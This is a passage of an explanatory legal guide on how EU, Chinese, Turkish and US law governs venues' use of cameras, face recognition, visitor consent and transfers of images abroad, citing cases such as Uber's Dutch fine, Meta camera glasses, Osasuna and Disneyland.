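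The set-up vendors most often advertise as safe is a local data centre with a foreign owner. If the owner gives images to its home country's authorities, that handover is a transfer. If the owner does so against the venue's instructions, the Board treats it as an independent controller for that act. The venue can't prevent this by itself, but it has to assess the possibility before it hires the company, because the GDPR lets venues use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees.

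The Board's example of an online shopper, Maria, helps classify visitors' uploads. When Maria types her address into a foreign clothing shop's website, she makes no transfer. If the shop aims its site at the EU, the GDPR applies to it directly, and the shop makes a transfer when it passes her details to a contractor outside the EU. If Maria instead books a New York hotel through a travel agency in the EU, the agency makes a transfer when it forwards the booking. Like the agency, a museum makes a transfer when its app collects visitors' photographs and sends them to a foreign model.

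It is less clear who the exporter is when the museum's app contains a vendor's code that sends the photograph directly to the vendor. The Board says data disclosed through cookies comes from the website's operator, not from the person browsing. An app built this way looks much the same, so the museum should assume it is the exporter.

If a vendor keeps clips for its own purposes, the venue needs a legal basis for letting it use visitors' images that way, and any transfer needs terms that fit a recipient acting as a controller. If the vendor and its servers are all in the EU, only the first requirement applies. These answers cover only EU law. Other countries have different rules, and Japan and Hong Kong, for example, have their own approaches to cloud services.

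### Uber and the recipient already under EU law

A vendor isn't exempt from transfer paperwork just because the GDPR already applies to it, though vendors sometimes tell venues otherwise. The broad reading of monitoring in the Clearview case makes it more plausible that the GDPR applies to these vendors, but it doesn't exempt them. Uber made the same argument, and in August 2024 the Dutch regulator announced a €290 million fine against it.

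The case began in France, where more than 170 Uber drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights group, which took the matter to the French regulator. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Uber had been storing drivers' account details, location data, photographs, payment details and identity documents on servers in the United States, along with some drivers' criminal and medical records. Uber B.V. in Amsterdam and Uber Technologies Inc. in San Francisco jointly decided how to use the data.

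In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the Privacy Shield, the arrangement that had let companies send data to certified American firms. Uber then relied on standard contractual clauses between its two companies, but removed them in August 2021. It didn't join the Privacy Shield's successor until late 2023, so for more than two years it had neither the clauses nor the new arrangement in place.

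Uber's main defence was that the transfer rules didn't apply because both companies were already subject to the GDPR. It argued that the drivers' data had the regulation's full protection in San Francisco as well as in Amsterdam, so a contract promising the same protection would add nothing. The European Commission had given this argument some support in June 2021, when it approved new contract clauses but allowed companies to use them only where the GDPR did not apply to the importer's processing. The law firm Paul Hastings wrote that this seemed to suggest that exporters didn't have to comply with the transfer rules at all when the importer was subject to the GDPR.

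The regulator disagreed. The rules cover any transfer to another country, with no exception for a recipient that is itself subject to the GDPR. They also address the risk that the recipient's own government may demand the data under local law, which applying the GDPR to the recipient can't prevent. The Board gives the same reason for its third condition, and adds that it can be hard to enforce the GDPR, or to get redress, against a company outside Europe. Clearview's unpaid fines are an example. The Commission's wording meant only that one set of clauses didn't fit Uber's situation, and Uber still needed a safeguard.

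Uber also argued that even if these were transfers, they fell under the GDPR's exception for transfers necessary to perform a contract, in this case its contracts with drivers. The regulator replied that this exception is narrow and suits occasional transfers, whereas Uber's were continuous and part of its ordinary business. The transfers were also not strictly necessary, since a driver's contract is about rides and payments, and Uber had not shown that it could perform the contract only by keeping the data in the United States.

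Uber had a fair complaint that there were no standard clauses for importers already under the GDPR. The Board acknowledged the gap and encouraged the Commission to draft a set. Until then, a company in Uber's position could have written its own clauses and asked a regulator to authorise them, which is slow, or kept the data in Europe, which is expensive. The gap might be a reason for a smaller fine, but it is a weaker reason for reading the transfer rules as if they didn't apply.

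Uber called the fine unjustified and said it would contest it. Under Dutch law, a company first objects to the regulator and can then go to court, and the regulator doesn't collect the money in the meantime. When it announced the fine, the regulator expected the process to take about four years, which would put a final decision in 2028. Until then, the decision is the regulator's view, though it matches the Board's guidelines.

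The case also limits how far a venue can rely on Maria's example. Much like Maria with the clothing shop, the drivers entered their details into an app that sent them to American servers. The regulator still found a transfer, because a Dutch company was behind the app and made the data available to the American one. A photo booth that a local company runs jointly with a foreign one would be in a similar position.

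### Camera glasses worn by visitors

A visitor can also send strangers' images abroad without the venue's involvement. Camera glasses, such as those Meta developed with Ray-Ban, look like ordinary glasses but have a small camera in the frame. Many can send images from the camera to an AI model that answers the wearer's questions.

The wearer is the first person responsible for those images. A private individual can be a controller, although the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. In September 2026 the Dutch regulator said that exceptions sometimes apply to personal use, but that the privacy rules apply as soon as someone shares or publishes the images (Dagblad010, *AP waarschuwt voor filmen met camerabril*, 2026). Sharing therefore requires permission from everyone in the picture, according to *AP says sharing images from Meta glasses is not allowed* (Quell, 2026). The regulator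 also said that the small recording light on many models doesn't inform bystanders well enough.

Hamburg's regulator reached a stricter conclusion that month, after taking apart a pair of Meta's glasses and analysing the data their app sends. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the regulator's view that wearers may generally not record anyone beyond close family and friends, because bystanders get too little notice to give informed consent. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports that it held both wearers and Meta responsible. Meta is separately responsible for what it does with the recordings afterwards, and the regulator found that it will usually lack a legal basis for training its models on them. Training can also involve human review. Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Glasses Footage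 Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments*, cites BBC reporting that outsourced workers who label the footage had come across deeply personal scenes.

It is less settled who is responsible for the export. Taken literally, the Board's three conditions could make a tourist an exporter. If the household exemption doesn't apply, the wearer is a controller under the GDPR who makes bystanders' images available to a company that may be abroad. The Board gives no example of this, and a tourist cannot realistically negotiate a data-transfer contract with a technology company. The result is more sensible where the maker serves its European users through an EU company, as Meta does from Ireland. The wearer then sends the images to the Irish company, which is responsible for any transfer to its American parent. A cheaper brand with no European company has nobody to take on that responsibility.

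In its next statement, in November 2026, the Dutch regulator advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for now, after studying six models on sale in the Netherlands. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that the glasses' AI functions process data on external servers, mostly outside the EU, and that users get too little information about which models or companies receive it. On nearly all six, the recording light was hard to see and easy to tape over, and most kept filming with it covered, although the manufacturers had said this was impossible. Several had security flaws that could let a person nearby view the recordings or operate the camera.

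In September it had also recommended that places such as hospitals, courthouses and religious buildings ban the glasses in their house rules. In November it extended this advice to owners and managers of premises generally, including museums, stadiums and pools. Venues have no legal duty to follow the advice, and a venue that doesn't follow it doesn't thereby become the controller of its visitors' recordings. But a venue that lends out camera glasses itself, for example as a museum guide, decides why visitors use them and has to treat the images as it would those from its own cameras.

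A ban on wearing the glasses is awkward to enforce because staff can't easily tell them from ordinary glasses, and some visitors will have them fitted with prescription lenses. The regulator said the technology can help people with poor sight or low literacy. A pool has good reason to ban the glasses outright in changing rooms and at the water's edge. In a museum, a ban on recording would be easier to defend, with an exception for visitors who need the glasses to find their way or read the labels.

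Gore-Langton (2026), in *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*, reports that the consumers' association Consumentenbond and the foundations Offlimits and The Firewall asked an Amsterdam court on 26 November to ban the sale of Meta's glasses in the Netherlands. The court expected to rule in December. Even if it grants the ban, visitors will still arrive with glasses they bought earlier or abroad.

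## Getting consent at the venue, or finding another legal basis

A venue operator needs a legal basis for capturing and analysing visitors' images, wherever the images are sent. Consent is hard to rely on for cameras because an operator can't get valid consent from everyone who walks past. EU law offers other legal bases for ordinary video analysis, but it usually requires explicit consent for face templates. An operator who wants to scan faces therefore has to design the entrance so that people who refuse can get in without being scanned.

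### What makes consent valid

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" sign of someone's wishes, made by a statement or another clear action. The European Data Protection Board explains the definition in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). Consent is free only if a person can refuse it, or withdraw it later, without losing out, such as by paying substantially more. It is specific if it covers a stated purpose, so a season-ticket holder who agrees to a face scan at the turnstile hasn't agreed to the club using the scan for advertising. It is informed if the visitor knows, before deciding, who wants the image and why.

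The operator must also be able to prove that each person agreed and let people withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, both of which are harder at a turnstile than on a website. For face templates, consent must also be explicit, for example a tick in a box beside a sentence that describes the scan. Looking into a camera isn't enough, because the person hasn't stated that they agree to anything.

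Consent also doesn't justify collecting data that the purpose doesn't require. The Board thinks public authorities are unlikely to be able to rely on consent, because people seldom have a realistic way of refusing them. This affects the many pools, museums and parks that cities own. A city can still ask for consent to something optional. The Board's example is an email list about roadworks, where people who don't sign up can read the same news on the city's website.

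| Practice | Valid consent under EU law? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A sign at the entrance | No | Walking past a sign isn't a clear act of agreement |
| A clause in the ticket terms | Almost never | The buyer can't refuse the clause and keep the ticket |
| A gate that opens only for a face scan | No | Anyone who refuses stays outside |
| A face gate beside an equal alternative | Yes, if the operator asks before scanning | Refusing costs the visitor nothing |
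| A parent agreeing for a child | Possibly, on the same conditions | The parent needs a real choice too |

The operator still needs the sign, since visitors have a right to know about cameras whatever the legal basis, but it can't treat their arrival as consent.

According to Biometric Update's *Biometrics in live event venues face pushback from privacy regulators*, new ticket terms for the 2025 Australian Open required visitors to acknowledge cameras "that may incorporate facial recognition technology". The media scholar Mark Andrejevic objected that anyone who wants to see the tennis has to accept the terms. Australian law would decide that dispute, but under the GDPR the clause would be very unlikely to count as valid consent. The European Data Protection Board presumes that consent isn't free if it is a non-negotiable part of the terms, as when a photo-editing app won't work unless users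 let it track their location for advertising.

The clearest ruling on entry by face scan alone came in October 2024, when the Dutch data-protection authority found that eight holiday parks had broken the law by scanning the faces of guests, including children, who wanted to use the pools and playgrounds. *Vacation parks broke privacy rules by using face scanning* (NL Times, 2024) reports that the parks hadn't told guests they could refuse. The authority said they should have offered a wristband or a pass. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, described the parks' offer as "if you want to swim, you have to give up your data". Seven parks changed their practice, and the authority gave the eighth until the start of December to stop or face a fine or penalty. It didn't name the parks.

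So a wristband would have done much to make the scans lawful, if it was a real alternative. The Board expects the other route to involve no extra cost or restriction, and to work for people whom the device can't read or who can't use it because of a disability. Waiting time matters as well. If a theme park keeps four of its 48 entrance lanes free of face recognition and a quarter of its visitors prefer those four, each will have more than three times as many people as each of the other lanes. Visitors who would rather not be scanned will then join the shorter queue, and the consent the operator records will mostly reflect a wish to avoid waiting.

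The rule about alternatives has one exception. If a museum exhibit demonstrates face recognition, a visitor who refuses the scan can't take part, because the scan is the exhibit. The same reasoning applies to an AI photo attraction when it uses a visitor's photograph to make the souvenir. It doesn't extend to keeping the photograph to train a model, because the souvenir can be made without that.

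A parent's consent is valid only if the parent is free to refuse. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined a school that had relied on consent to track one class's attendance by face recognition. According to Mondaq, the regulator held the consent invalid because of the imbalance of power between the school and its pupils. A family at a pool is freer to refuse than a pupil in a classroom, but a parent whose children are already in their swimming costumes is still poorly placed to do so. The GDPR's rule that children can consent from 16, or from a lower age of at least 13 if a country sets one, covers only online services offered directly to them. At a venue's entrance, national law determines who can consent for a child. Operators should expect some groups, such as a school class with its teacher, to have no adult with that authority.

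### The people who never took part

Bystanders are the hardest case because an operator that relies on consent for a camera has to make sure that everyone who enters the filmed area has given it. Even a face-matching system that looks only for people who signed up has to scan everyone's face to find them.

The Board applies the consent requirement strictly. For example, a hotel that uses facial recognition to alert its manager when a VIP arrives needs consent from every guest the camera scans, not only from the VIPs. Deleting the other guests' face templates immediately doesn't remove this requirement, because the system created them to identify people. If someone withdraws consent, the operator has to find that person in its recordings, and the quickest way is to search everyone's faces again.

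Layout does more than paperwork to keep cameras from capturing people who haven't consented. A concert hall can have one entrance with face recognition and another without, set far enough apart that the cameras at the first never capture people using the second. The Board also suggests a scanner inside an enclosed gantry, or one that starts only after the visitor presses a button. A photo booth needs a solid backdrop so that its camera doesn't capture the queue. Surroundings are hardest to control with a museum app, but the app can blur other people's faces on the visitor's phone before it uploads anything.

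### When video analysis needs no consent

For ordinary cameras, a private operator in the EU normally relies on legitimate interests. This legal basis lets the operator use personal data when necessary for a real interest of its own or somebody else's, unless the interests or rights of the people whose data it uses override that interest. The operator has to assess this for its own site and write the assessment down.

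A shopping mall that wants software to detect falls on an escalator needs a real and current interest. A log of accidents on that escalator is good evidence of one, while national statistics or a "for your safety" sign are too vague. The mall then has to ask whether something less intrusive would work, such as better lighting, a slower escalator or an attendant at busy times. Finally, it weighs its interest against the shoppers'. A camera that covers only the escalator, analyses the picture on site and records nothing unless somebody falls has a good chance of passing. The same software is unlikely to pass in a toilet, because the Board regards filming there as disproportionate even to prevent accidents.

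Filming visitors is harder to justify in leisure venues than in shops or banks. The Board asks what a reasonable outsider would expect, and lists parks, cinemas, fitness facilities and restaurant tables among the places where people can expect not to be monitored, so visitors' interests will often prevail there. Putting up a sign doesn't change this, since otherwise any operator could lower people's expectations by announcing that it films them. A severe danger, such as drowning, can outweigh visitors' interests, but the cameras should cover the water and not the sunbathing lawn.

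Visitors may also object to filming based on legitimate interests. The operator then has to stop filming that person unless it has compelling grounds or needs the images for a legal claim. Few camera systems can leave out one visitor. Public bodies can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks. A city-run pool has to point to a public task laid down in law, and the Catalan council that wanted to film bathers failed because it had none.

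### Why a face template needs more

A separate article of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data, including face templates, to identify someone unless one of its listed exceptions applies. The operator needs one of these exceptions as well as an ordinary legal basis, and legitimate interests is not a listed exception. The article covers software that recognises the same shopper on a second visit, even if nobody knows the shopper's name, but not software that only estimates age or sex.

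Trojánek (2026), in *Kamer analyzujících obličeje v Česku přibývá*, describes cameras at Traficon, a Czech chain of tobacconists, that estimate customers' age and sex. Staff can then tell when a minor is in the shop, and screens can show suitable advertising. According to one press report, women saw jewellery, men motorcycles and children LEGO. Trojánek, who writes for a Czech digital-rights group, scorns the company's claim to be protecting minors but accepts that the system works by estimate, without a database or a history of visits. If so, the rules on biometric data don't apply. The cameras still capture recognisable people, so Traficon needs a legitimate interest that outweighs those people's interests, and aiming advertisements at children is a weak one.

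A private operator that does make templates can usually rely only on the exception for explicit consent. Another exception protects the life of someone who cannot consent. A third covers a substantial public interest set out in national or EU law. A football club would normally need such a law to search the crowd for banned supporters, because neither they nor everyone around them will agree to the scan. After crowd trouble in May 2026, the management of Slavia Prague wanted to switch on the face recognition that its cameras already had. It backed down, which Trojánek thinks was probably because of the prospect of heavy fines.

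The EU AI Act adds duties but doesn't provide a legal basis for scanning faces. Since February 2025 it has banned most live face recognition from a distance in public places for law enforcement. That ban applies to the police and anyone acting for them, so it is mainly the GDPR that restricts a club from running its own searches. The Act classes such searches as high-risk, and at least two people will have to confirm a match before the club acts on it. A gate that only checks whether a person is the holder of a particular ticket is not in this class.

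The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Biometric Update reports a provisional EU agreement to postpone them, and both the Council and the Parliament had gone into the talks proposing 2 December 2027 as the new date for biometric systems. A smaller duty took effect in August 2026 and requires operators that use AI to sort people by bodily features, as Traficon does, to tell those people they are doing so.

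The proposed EU exception for biometric checks under a person's "sole control" is still awaiting negotiation. So for now, a gate that reads a biometric template from a visitor's phone needs explicit consent, like any other biometric gate.

### Separate consent in China

Article 26 of China's privacy law covers cameras in public places. *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) explains that such equipment should in principle serve only public security, and that using the images for anything else requires each person's separate consent. General terms or a notice on the wall don't meet that standard.

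In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published a case that HexCode calls the first public enforcement of Article 26 it had seen. A property company in Chongqing had installed more than ten image-capturing devices at its premises and stored over 5,000 items of customers' face data, which it used to identify customers and match them with estate agents and others for marketing. According to the regulator's statement, reprinted in 扬子晚报's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全、数据安全、个人信息保护等领域执法典型案例* (2026), the company had neither explained this truthfully and fully nor obtained separate consent. The local regulator ordered it to correct the practice and imposed a warning and a fine of an unstated amount. A shopping mall that recognises returning customers for its sales staff would be doing much the same thing.

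A court in the same city ruled on a housing estate where the management company had announced face recognition at the only entrance. Residents could enter by face alone, or with an identity card and a face check. One resident sued, and the company argued that residents had agreed because nobody objected to its notice. 郭 (2026), in *小区强制“刷脸”进门，业主将物业告上法庭*, reports that the court ordered the company to delete the resident's data and provide another reasonable way in. China's supreme court added the judgment to its library of reference cases on 29 September 2026. The ruling concerns homes, which people can't avoid as they can avoid a theme park, but its point that each individual must consent to a face scan applies to both.

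In a third Chinese case, a machine in a Shanghai park photographed visitors and used an app to generate a free AI picture of them with their "future baby". After a volunteer reported it, prosecutors in the city's Huangpu district found that it neither told visitors how their facial images would be used nor asked for separate consent. *景区商场AI拍照机暗藏哪些安全风险？* (2026), from China's national radio site 央广网, reports that forensic examiners recovered more than 10,000 photographs from the device, some clearly showing the faces of passers-by. The app bundled its service agreement with its privacy policy and made users accept permanent storage. In a settlement with the prosecutors, the company deleted the data, rewrote the policy and let users close their accounts.

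The problem probably goes well beyond one park. A reporter posing as a venue operator asked several manufacturers about such machines, which sell for 18,000 to 30,000 yuan. The manufacturers said the machines generally have no consent step and save photographs automatically. One salesperson said that whoever manages the machine can download the pictures in bulk. A park that uses one without having the vendor change the software is therefore likely to break the law.

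It is less clear whether such a machine can ever be lawful in a Chinese public place. Li Huaisheng, a law professor interviewed by the broadcaster, said that face recognition equipment there must be necessary for public security, which a souvenir photograph plainly isn't. HexCode interprets the rules as allowing other purposes with separate consent. The Shanghai settlement fits HexCode's interpretation better, since it required the company to repair the service, not remove it.

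### When even explicit consent fails

Turkey's data-protection board went further in June 2026 with Decision 2026/921, on employers who record attendance by fingerprint, face, voice or similar features. According to Daily Sabah's *Türkiye watchdog says biometric tracking in workplaces illegal*, the board held that nothing in the law justifies this, even if workers give explicit consent. Employers are to use cards, PINs or signature sheets instead. A law firm's more guarded account, *Recent Developments in the Protection of Biometric Data*, says the board found it debatable whether an employee's consent is ever fully free, so that relying on it carries serious legal risk, and that high-security sites may be treated differently.

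The decision applies directly to a stadium that uses face recognition to clock its stewards in. Visitors don't depend on the stadium for their wages, so the argument about unequal power is weaker for them. But the argument about necessity is no weaker, because a card can open a turnstile just as well as it can record a shift.

The board had already applied that reasoning to paying customers. In 2019 it ruled that gyms' use of members' hand and palm prints to control entry was disproportionate, since a card or radio tag would have worked. It also doubted that members had agreed freely when the gym made consent a condition of using the service. It ordered the gyms to stop and to delete the data. A Turkish venue that offered a card as an alternative to the scanner would resolve the doubt about free choice, but not the finding that the prints were unnecessary.

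### Disneyland and the American state laws

In the United States, a visitor's protection against face scans depends on the state. Disney introduced face recognition at the entrances of its two California theme parks in late April 2026. The Miami Herald's *Disney accused of misusing facial recognition technology* reports that the system turns a guest's face into a numerical identifier and matches it with ticket data. Disney says the system prevents fraud, makes re-entry easier and is optional. It also says it deletes the identifiers within 30 days unless it needs them for legal or fraud-prevention reasons. During an April visit, only four of the dozens of entrance lanes did not use face recognition.

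Summer Christine Duffield, who visited on 10 May, filed a proposed class action five days later in a federal court in New York, seeking more than $5 million. According to *Disney Facial Recognition Lawsuit Accuses 'Happiest Place on Earth'*, a summary on ClassAction.org, the complaint says that small signs decorated with Mickey Mouse shapes are easy to miss and that Disney should ask for written consent before it scans anyone. The complaint also challenges the reliance on parents' permission. Biometric Update's *Disney hit with class action over facial recognition at California parks* quotes its claim that children "cannot consent to such a profound invasion of privacy". If a court accepted that literally, no venue could rely on consent to scan a child's face.

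The complaint calls the 30-day promise illogical because Disney compares each face with a picture from the first use of a ticket or annual pass, which may be much older. But the promise could still be true if Disney kept the old photograph, computed a new identifier from it at each visit and deleted the identifier afterwards. It would protect visitors less than it appears to, though, since Disney could make the identifier again whenever it liked.

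Levine (2026), in *Disney Disneyland Facial Recognition Class Action (2026)*, reported in mid-August that Disney had not yet answered the suit and that the court had not ruled on anything. The claims rest on California's constitutional right to privacy, its consumer-protection laws and the general law against intrusion. Illinois law would have given the plaintiff a more direct route. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of someone's face, and lets individuals sue for $1,000 if the company was careless or $5,000 if it acted knowingly. Texas has a similar consent requirement, but only its attorney general can enforce it. In October 2026 a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to end a very large suit under the Illinois law over face scans in its Photos app, according to Holland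 (2026), in *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*.

The Illinois release resembles explicit consent in the EU, but Illinois law puts much less weight on whether the person could have refused. It even lets an employer make signing the release a condition of the job, a practice the Turkish board objects to. An operator with venues in several countries therefore can't assume that a signed Illinois form will be valid elsewhere.

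### The dispute over face ticketing

Operators defend face ticketing by saying that visitors choose it for its convenience. Dodger Stadium in Los Angeles lets fans who have signed up enter at certain gates without showing a ticket, and the nearby Intuit Dome has a separate lane for people who use their face as their ID. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, such systems have been mostly successful with both venues and fans. Operators also say that face ticketing ties each ticket to one person. Hybe, the South Korean company behind several K-pop groups, introduced its Face Pass in February 2025 to reduce scalping, and let fans opt out.

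Critics reply that venues managed without face recognition. Privacy International's *Moving Goalposts* (2026) reports that regulators in Spain and France intervened against systems at the football clubs Valencia, Osasuna and Metz, finding that less intrusive methods such as digital tickets worked and that pressure to take part undermined consent. The campaign group also warns that venues find new uses for face data once they have it. Madison Square Garden in New York reportedly used face recognition to turn away people connected with legal action against the venue. In South Korea, the opposition politician Lee Soo-jin pointed to the number of teenagers among Hybe's fans and proposed a bill requiring companies to prefer methods that don't need sensitive data.

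The Osasuna case shows how the Spanish and Dutch approaches differ. The club's system at its 23,500-seat stadium in Pamplona was opt-in, and supporters who declined could enter in the usual way. The Spanish regulator nevertheless fined the club €200,000 in December 2024, banned the system and ordered the deletion of the data. The club said it would appeal. The Dutch regulator had criticised the holiday parks for not offering a wristband, which implies that scanning could be lawful if visitors could choose a wristband instead. The Spanish approach also requires the scan to be necessary, which a club with working tickets will struggle to show.

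Osasuna's argument has some force. If a scan is unnecessary whenever a card would do, hardly any venue could use explicit consent for entry, although the GDPR lists it as an exception. The Board itself assumes, in its example of a concert hall with two entrances, that the one with face recognition can be lawful. But the Board also says that consent doesn't legitimise collecting data that the purpose doesn't need. These positions are easiest to reconcile if the templates stay on the supporters' own phones, as in one of the airport designs that the Board thought could comply. A club that wants to try face entry in the EU should start with that approach.

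An operator that relies on consent can argue that face scans shorten the queue, but it can't easily argue that they are needed to prevent fraud. If the venue offers an equal alternative, a scalper's customer will choose it, so the alternative has to check identity just as strictly, for instance by comparing a named ticket with an identity card. But then the venue can stop scalping without scanning faces. If it removes the alternative instead, consent is no longer freely given.

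In July 2026, the Czech festival Beats for Love required visitors to take off glasses and scarves at the entrance and have their faces photographed, so that it could link each picture to the chip in a wristband and stop the sale of fake tickets. Visitors learned of this shortly before the event. Trojánek calls this forced consent and thinks it may be illegal. If a steward compared the photograph by eye with the person wearing the wristband, there was no face template, and the festival could try to rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. If software made the comparison, the festival needed explicit consent, and visitors who had already paid for their tickets were hardly free to refuse.

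## Sending images out of the European Union and the United Kingdom

A venue operator needs one legal basis to analyse visitors' images and another to send them out of the EU. The GDPR offers three kinds of ground for transfers, in a fixed order. Article 45 allows transfers to countries that the European Commission has found to protect personal data adequately. Article 46 allows them where safeguards, usually a contract, bind the recipient. Article 49 lists exceptions, including explicit consent, but the European Data Protection Board tells exporters to try the first two routes before relying on an exception.

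### Countries with an adequacy decision

An adequacy decision is the easiest route because it lets images go to the approved country much as they would to another EU member state. The Commission's list includes Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Some decisions cover only certain organisations in a country. Canada's applies to commercial organisations under its federal privacy law, and the American one applies to companies that have joined a particular scheme.

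The operator has to check that the adequacy decision covers both its own vendor and anyone the vendor passes images to. The decision on Japan, for example, doesn't cover transfers to a Japanese vendor's support team in Vietnam. Under the EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021), an exporter that relies on an adequacy decision doesn't have to study the foreign country's law, but it must keep checking whether the decision has been withdrawn or annulled. It still needs a contract with its processor and proper security.

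The venue must tell visitors that their images go abroad and that an adequacy decision exists. The Board's guidelines on video cameras recommend mentioning a transfer outside the EU on the warning sign, because it might surprise people. A line such as "Images are analysed in South Korea, which the EU recognises as protecting personal data adequately" would be enough, with a link to the full notice.

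A regulator that doubts an adequacy decision is still bound by it and has to go to a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the decision is valid. The Court of Justice has invalidated two decisions on the United States after challenges of this kind.

### The American framework and its predecessors

In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked the Irish regulator to stop Facebook's Irish company from sending his data to the United States, arguing that American law did not protect it against surveillance. The regulator rejected the complaint because the European Commission had approved such transfers under an arrangement called Safe Harbour. The case reached the Court of Justice, which struck down Safe Harbour in 2015 (Schrems I). In July 2020 the court also struck down its replacement, the Privacy Shield (Schrems II). According to WilmerHale's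 *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), it did so because American surveillance failed to meet EU standards of privacy and redress.

In the second judgment, the Court also let standard contractual clauses stand, but held that an exporter using them must check whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to comply with the clauses. This check is now called a transfer impact assessment.

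The Commission approved the present arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It rests partly on a 2022 executive order by President Biden, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, where Europeans can complain. To take part in the framework, an American company certifies each year that it follows a set of privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reports that the framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026.

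An American vendor that isn't on the US government's public list of participants isn't covered, even if it protects data well. The operator should look up the exact company named in its contract, because a parent company may have certified when its subsidiary hasn't. It should also check that the entry is active and isn't limited to employee data.

The framework's definition of sensitive information doesn't mention biometric data such as face templates, but a participant must treat as sensitive any information that the sender has identified as sensitive. The operator should therefore label the templates as sensitive in the contract.

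### Latombe, Slaughter and the next challenge

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He challenged the independence of the Data Protection Review Court and the bulk collection of data by American agencies without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025, and he appealed on 31 October. He wants the Court of Justice to annul the decision or, failing that, to send the case back, according to the notice of appeal on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Court has allowed Microsoft to join the case on the Commission's side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). The Court had not ruled on the appeal by mid-November 2026.

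Even if Latombe loses, the ruling might settle little. EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that he sued the Commission directly instead of going through a national court, so he had to show that the decision affected him directly. The Court of Justice could find that he failed to show this and dismiss the appeal without ruling on American law. In such a direct action, EU judges also assess a decision on the facts at the time it was adopted, which here was July 2023.

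In March 2025 President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners without alleging misconduct. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court held that he could, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners from dismissal at will. This is the most serious recent development for the European Commission's adequacy decision, which had relied on that protection. The EDPB's *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a letter from the Board's chair, reminded the European Commission that an independent regulator is one of the key elements of adequacy and asked it to examine the consequences closely.

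Critics and the officials who run the framework disagree sharply about those consequences. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and wants the Commission to withdraw it (*US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). A more measured article on Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that an independent regulator is a precondition for adequacy, not one factor among many. Alex Greenstein of the US Department of Commerce told a conference in November that the FTC can and must still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not access by the government.

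Greenstein's answer shows that the FTC can still act, but not that it can act against the president's wishes, which is the point of requiring independence. The critics' argument is stronger here because the GDPR expressly mentions independent authorities.

The surveillance side is less clear. According to noyb, the Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive and is independent only because of an order that the president can change at any time. *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism* (IAPP, 2026), an opinion piece, rejects the claim that the Supreme Court's reasoning also undoes the review court. Schrems was drafting a new challenge in August and had not filed it by mid-November. If it reaches the Court of Justice through a national court, the judges can consider events since 2023. Until a court or the Commission acts, the framework is valid and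 operators may rely on it.

### Standard contractual clauses

If no adequacy decision covers the vendor, the transfer usually relies on standard contractual clauses. The Commission published the current text in June 2021. It has four versions, called modules, and the right one depends on each party's role.

| Who sends the images | Who receives them | Module |
|---|---|---|
| The venue | A foreign vendor that follows the venue's instructions | Controller to processor |
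| The venue's vendor in the EU | Its foreign parent or subcontractor | Processor to processor |
| The venue | A foreign vendor that also uses the images to improve its own product | Controller to controller, for that use |
| A vendor in the EU | A foreign venue that hired it | Processor to controller |

The parties can't weaken the clauses, but they have to complete the annexes. For a camera system, these should list the kinds of people filmed, including children, and whether the vendor makes face templates. They should also state how often images are sent (continuously, for a live feed), how long the vendor keeps them, which security measures apply and which subcontractors can see the images. If an annex lists only "customer images", neither a regulator nor the operator could tell what the clauses cover.

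Visitors can enforce many of the clauses against either company, even though they never signed them, and can ask for a copy. If a foreign authority demands images, the vendor must tell the operator where the law allows, and must challenge any demand it has good reason to think is unlawful. If the vendor can no longer comply with the clauses, the operator has to suspend the transfer. In its privacy notice, the operator must mention the clauses and explain how to get a copy, and can't describe the destination as adequate.

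If the GDPR applies directly to a vendor, the vendor falls into the gap that Uber complained about. Signing the clauses anyway is sensible, because the Dutch regulator fined Uber for having no transfer safeguard in place. Large vendors may instead offer binding corporate rules, which are internal rules that regulators approve for a whole group of companies, but approval takes too long for an operator to request them during a purchase.

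### A transfer impact assessment for a face gate

Signing the clauses is not enough if foreign law can override them. Suppose a theme park in Portugal lets season-ticket holders sign up for entry by face recognition, with their explicit consent. A gate camera sends a picture of each person in the lane to a vendor in Texas that hasn't joined the framework. The vendor's server makes a template from the picture, compares it with the stored templates and sends back a yes or no.

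The park starts by describing the transfer. The EDPB lists the points that matter, including the purpose, the kind of data, the sector, whether the data is readable or encrypted, whether the vendor stores it abroad or only views it from there, and whether it will move on to a third country. The park is sending readable pictures and templates, some of them of children. The vendor stores them in Texas and rents its computers from a large cloud company. *Transfer Impact Assessment* (2025), a practical guide from the French regulator CNIL, gives operators a format for this work.

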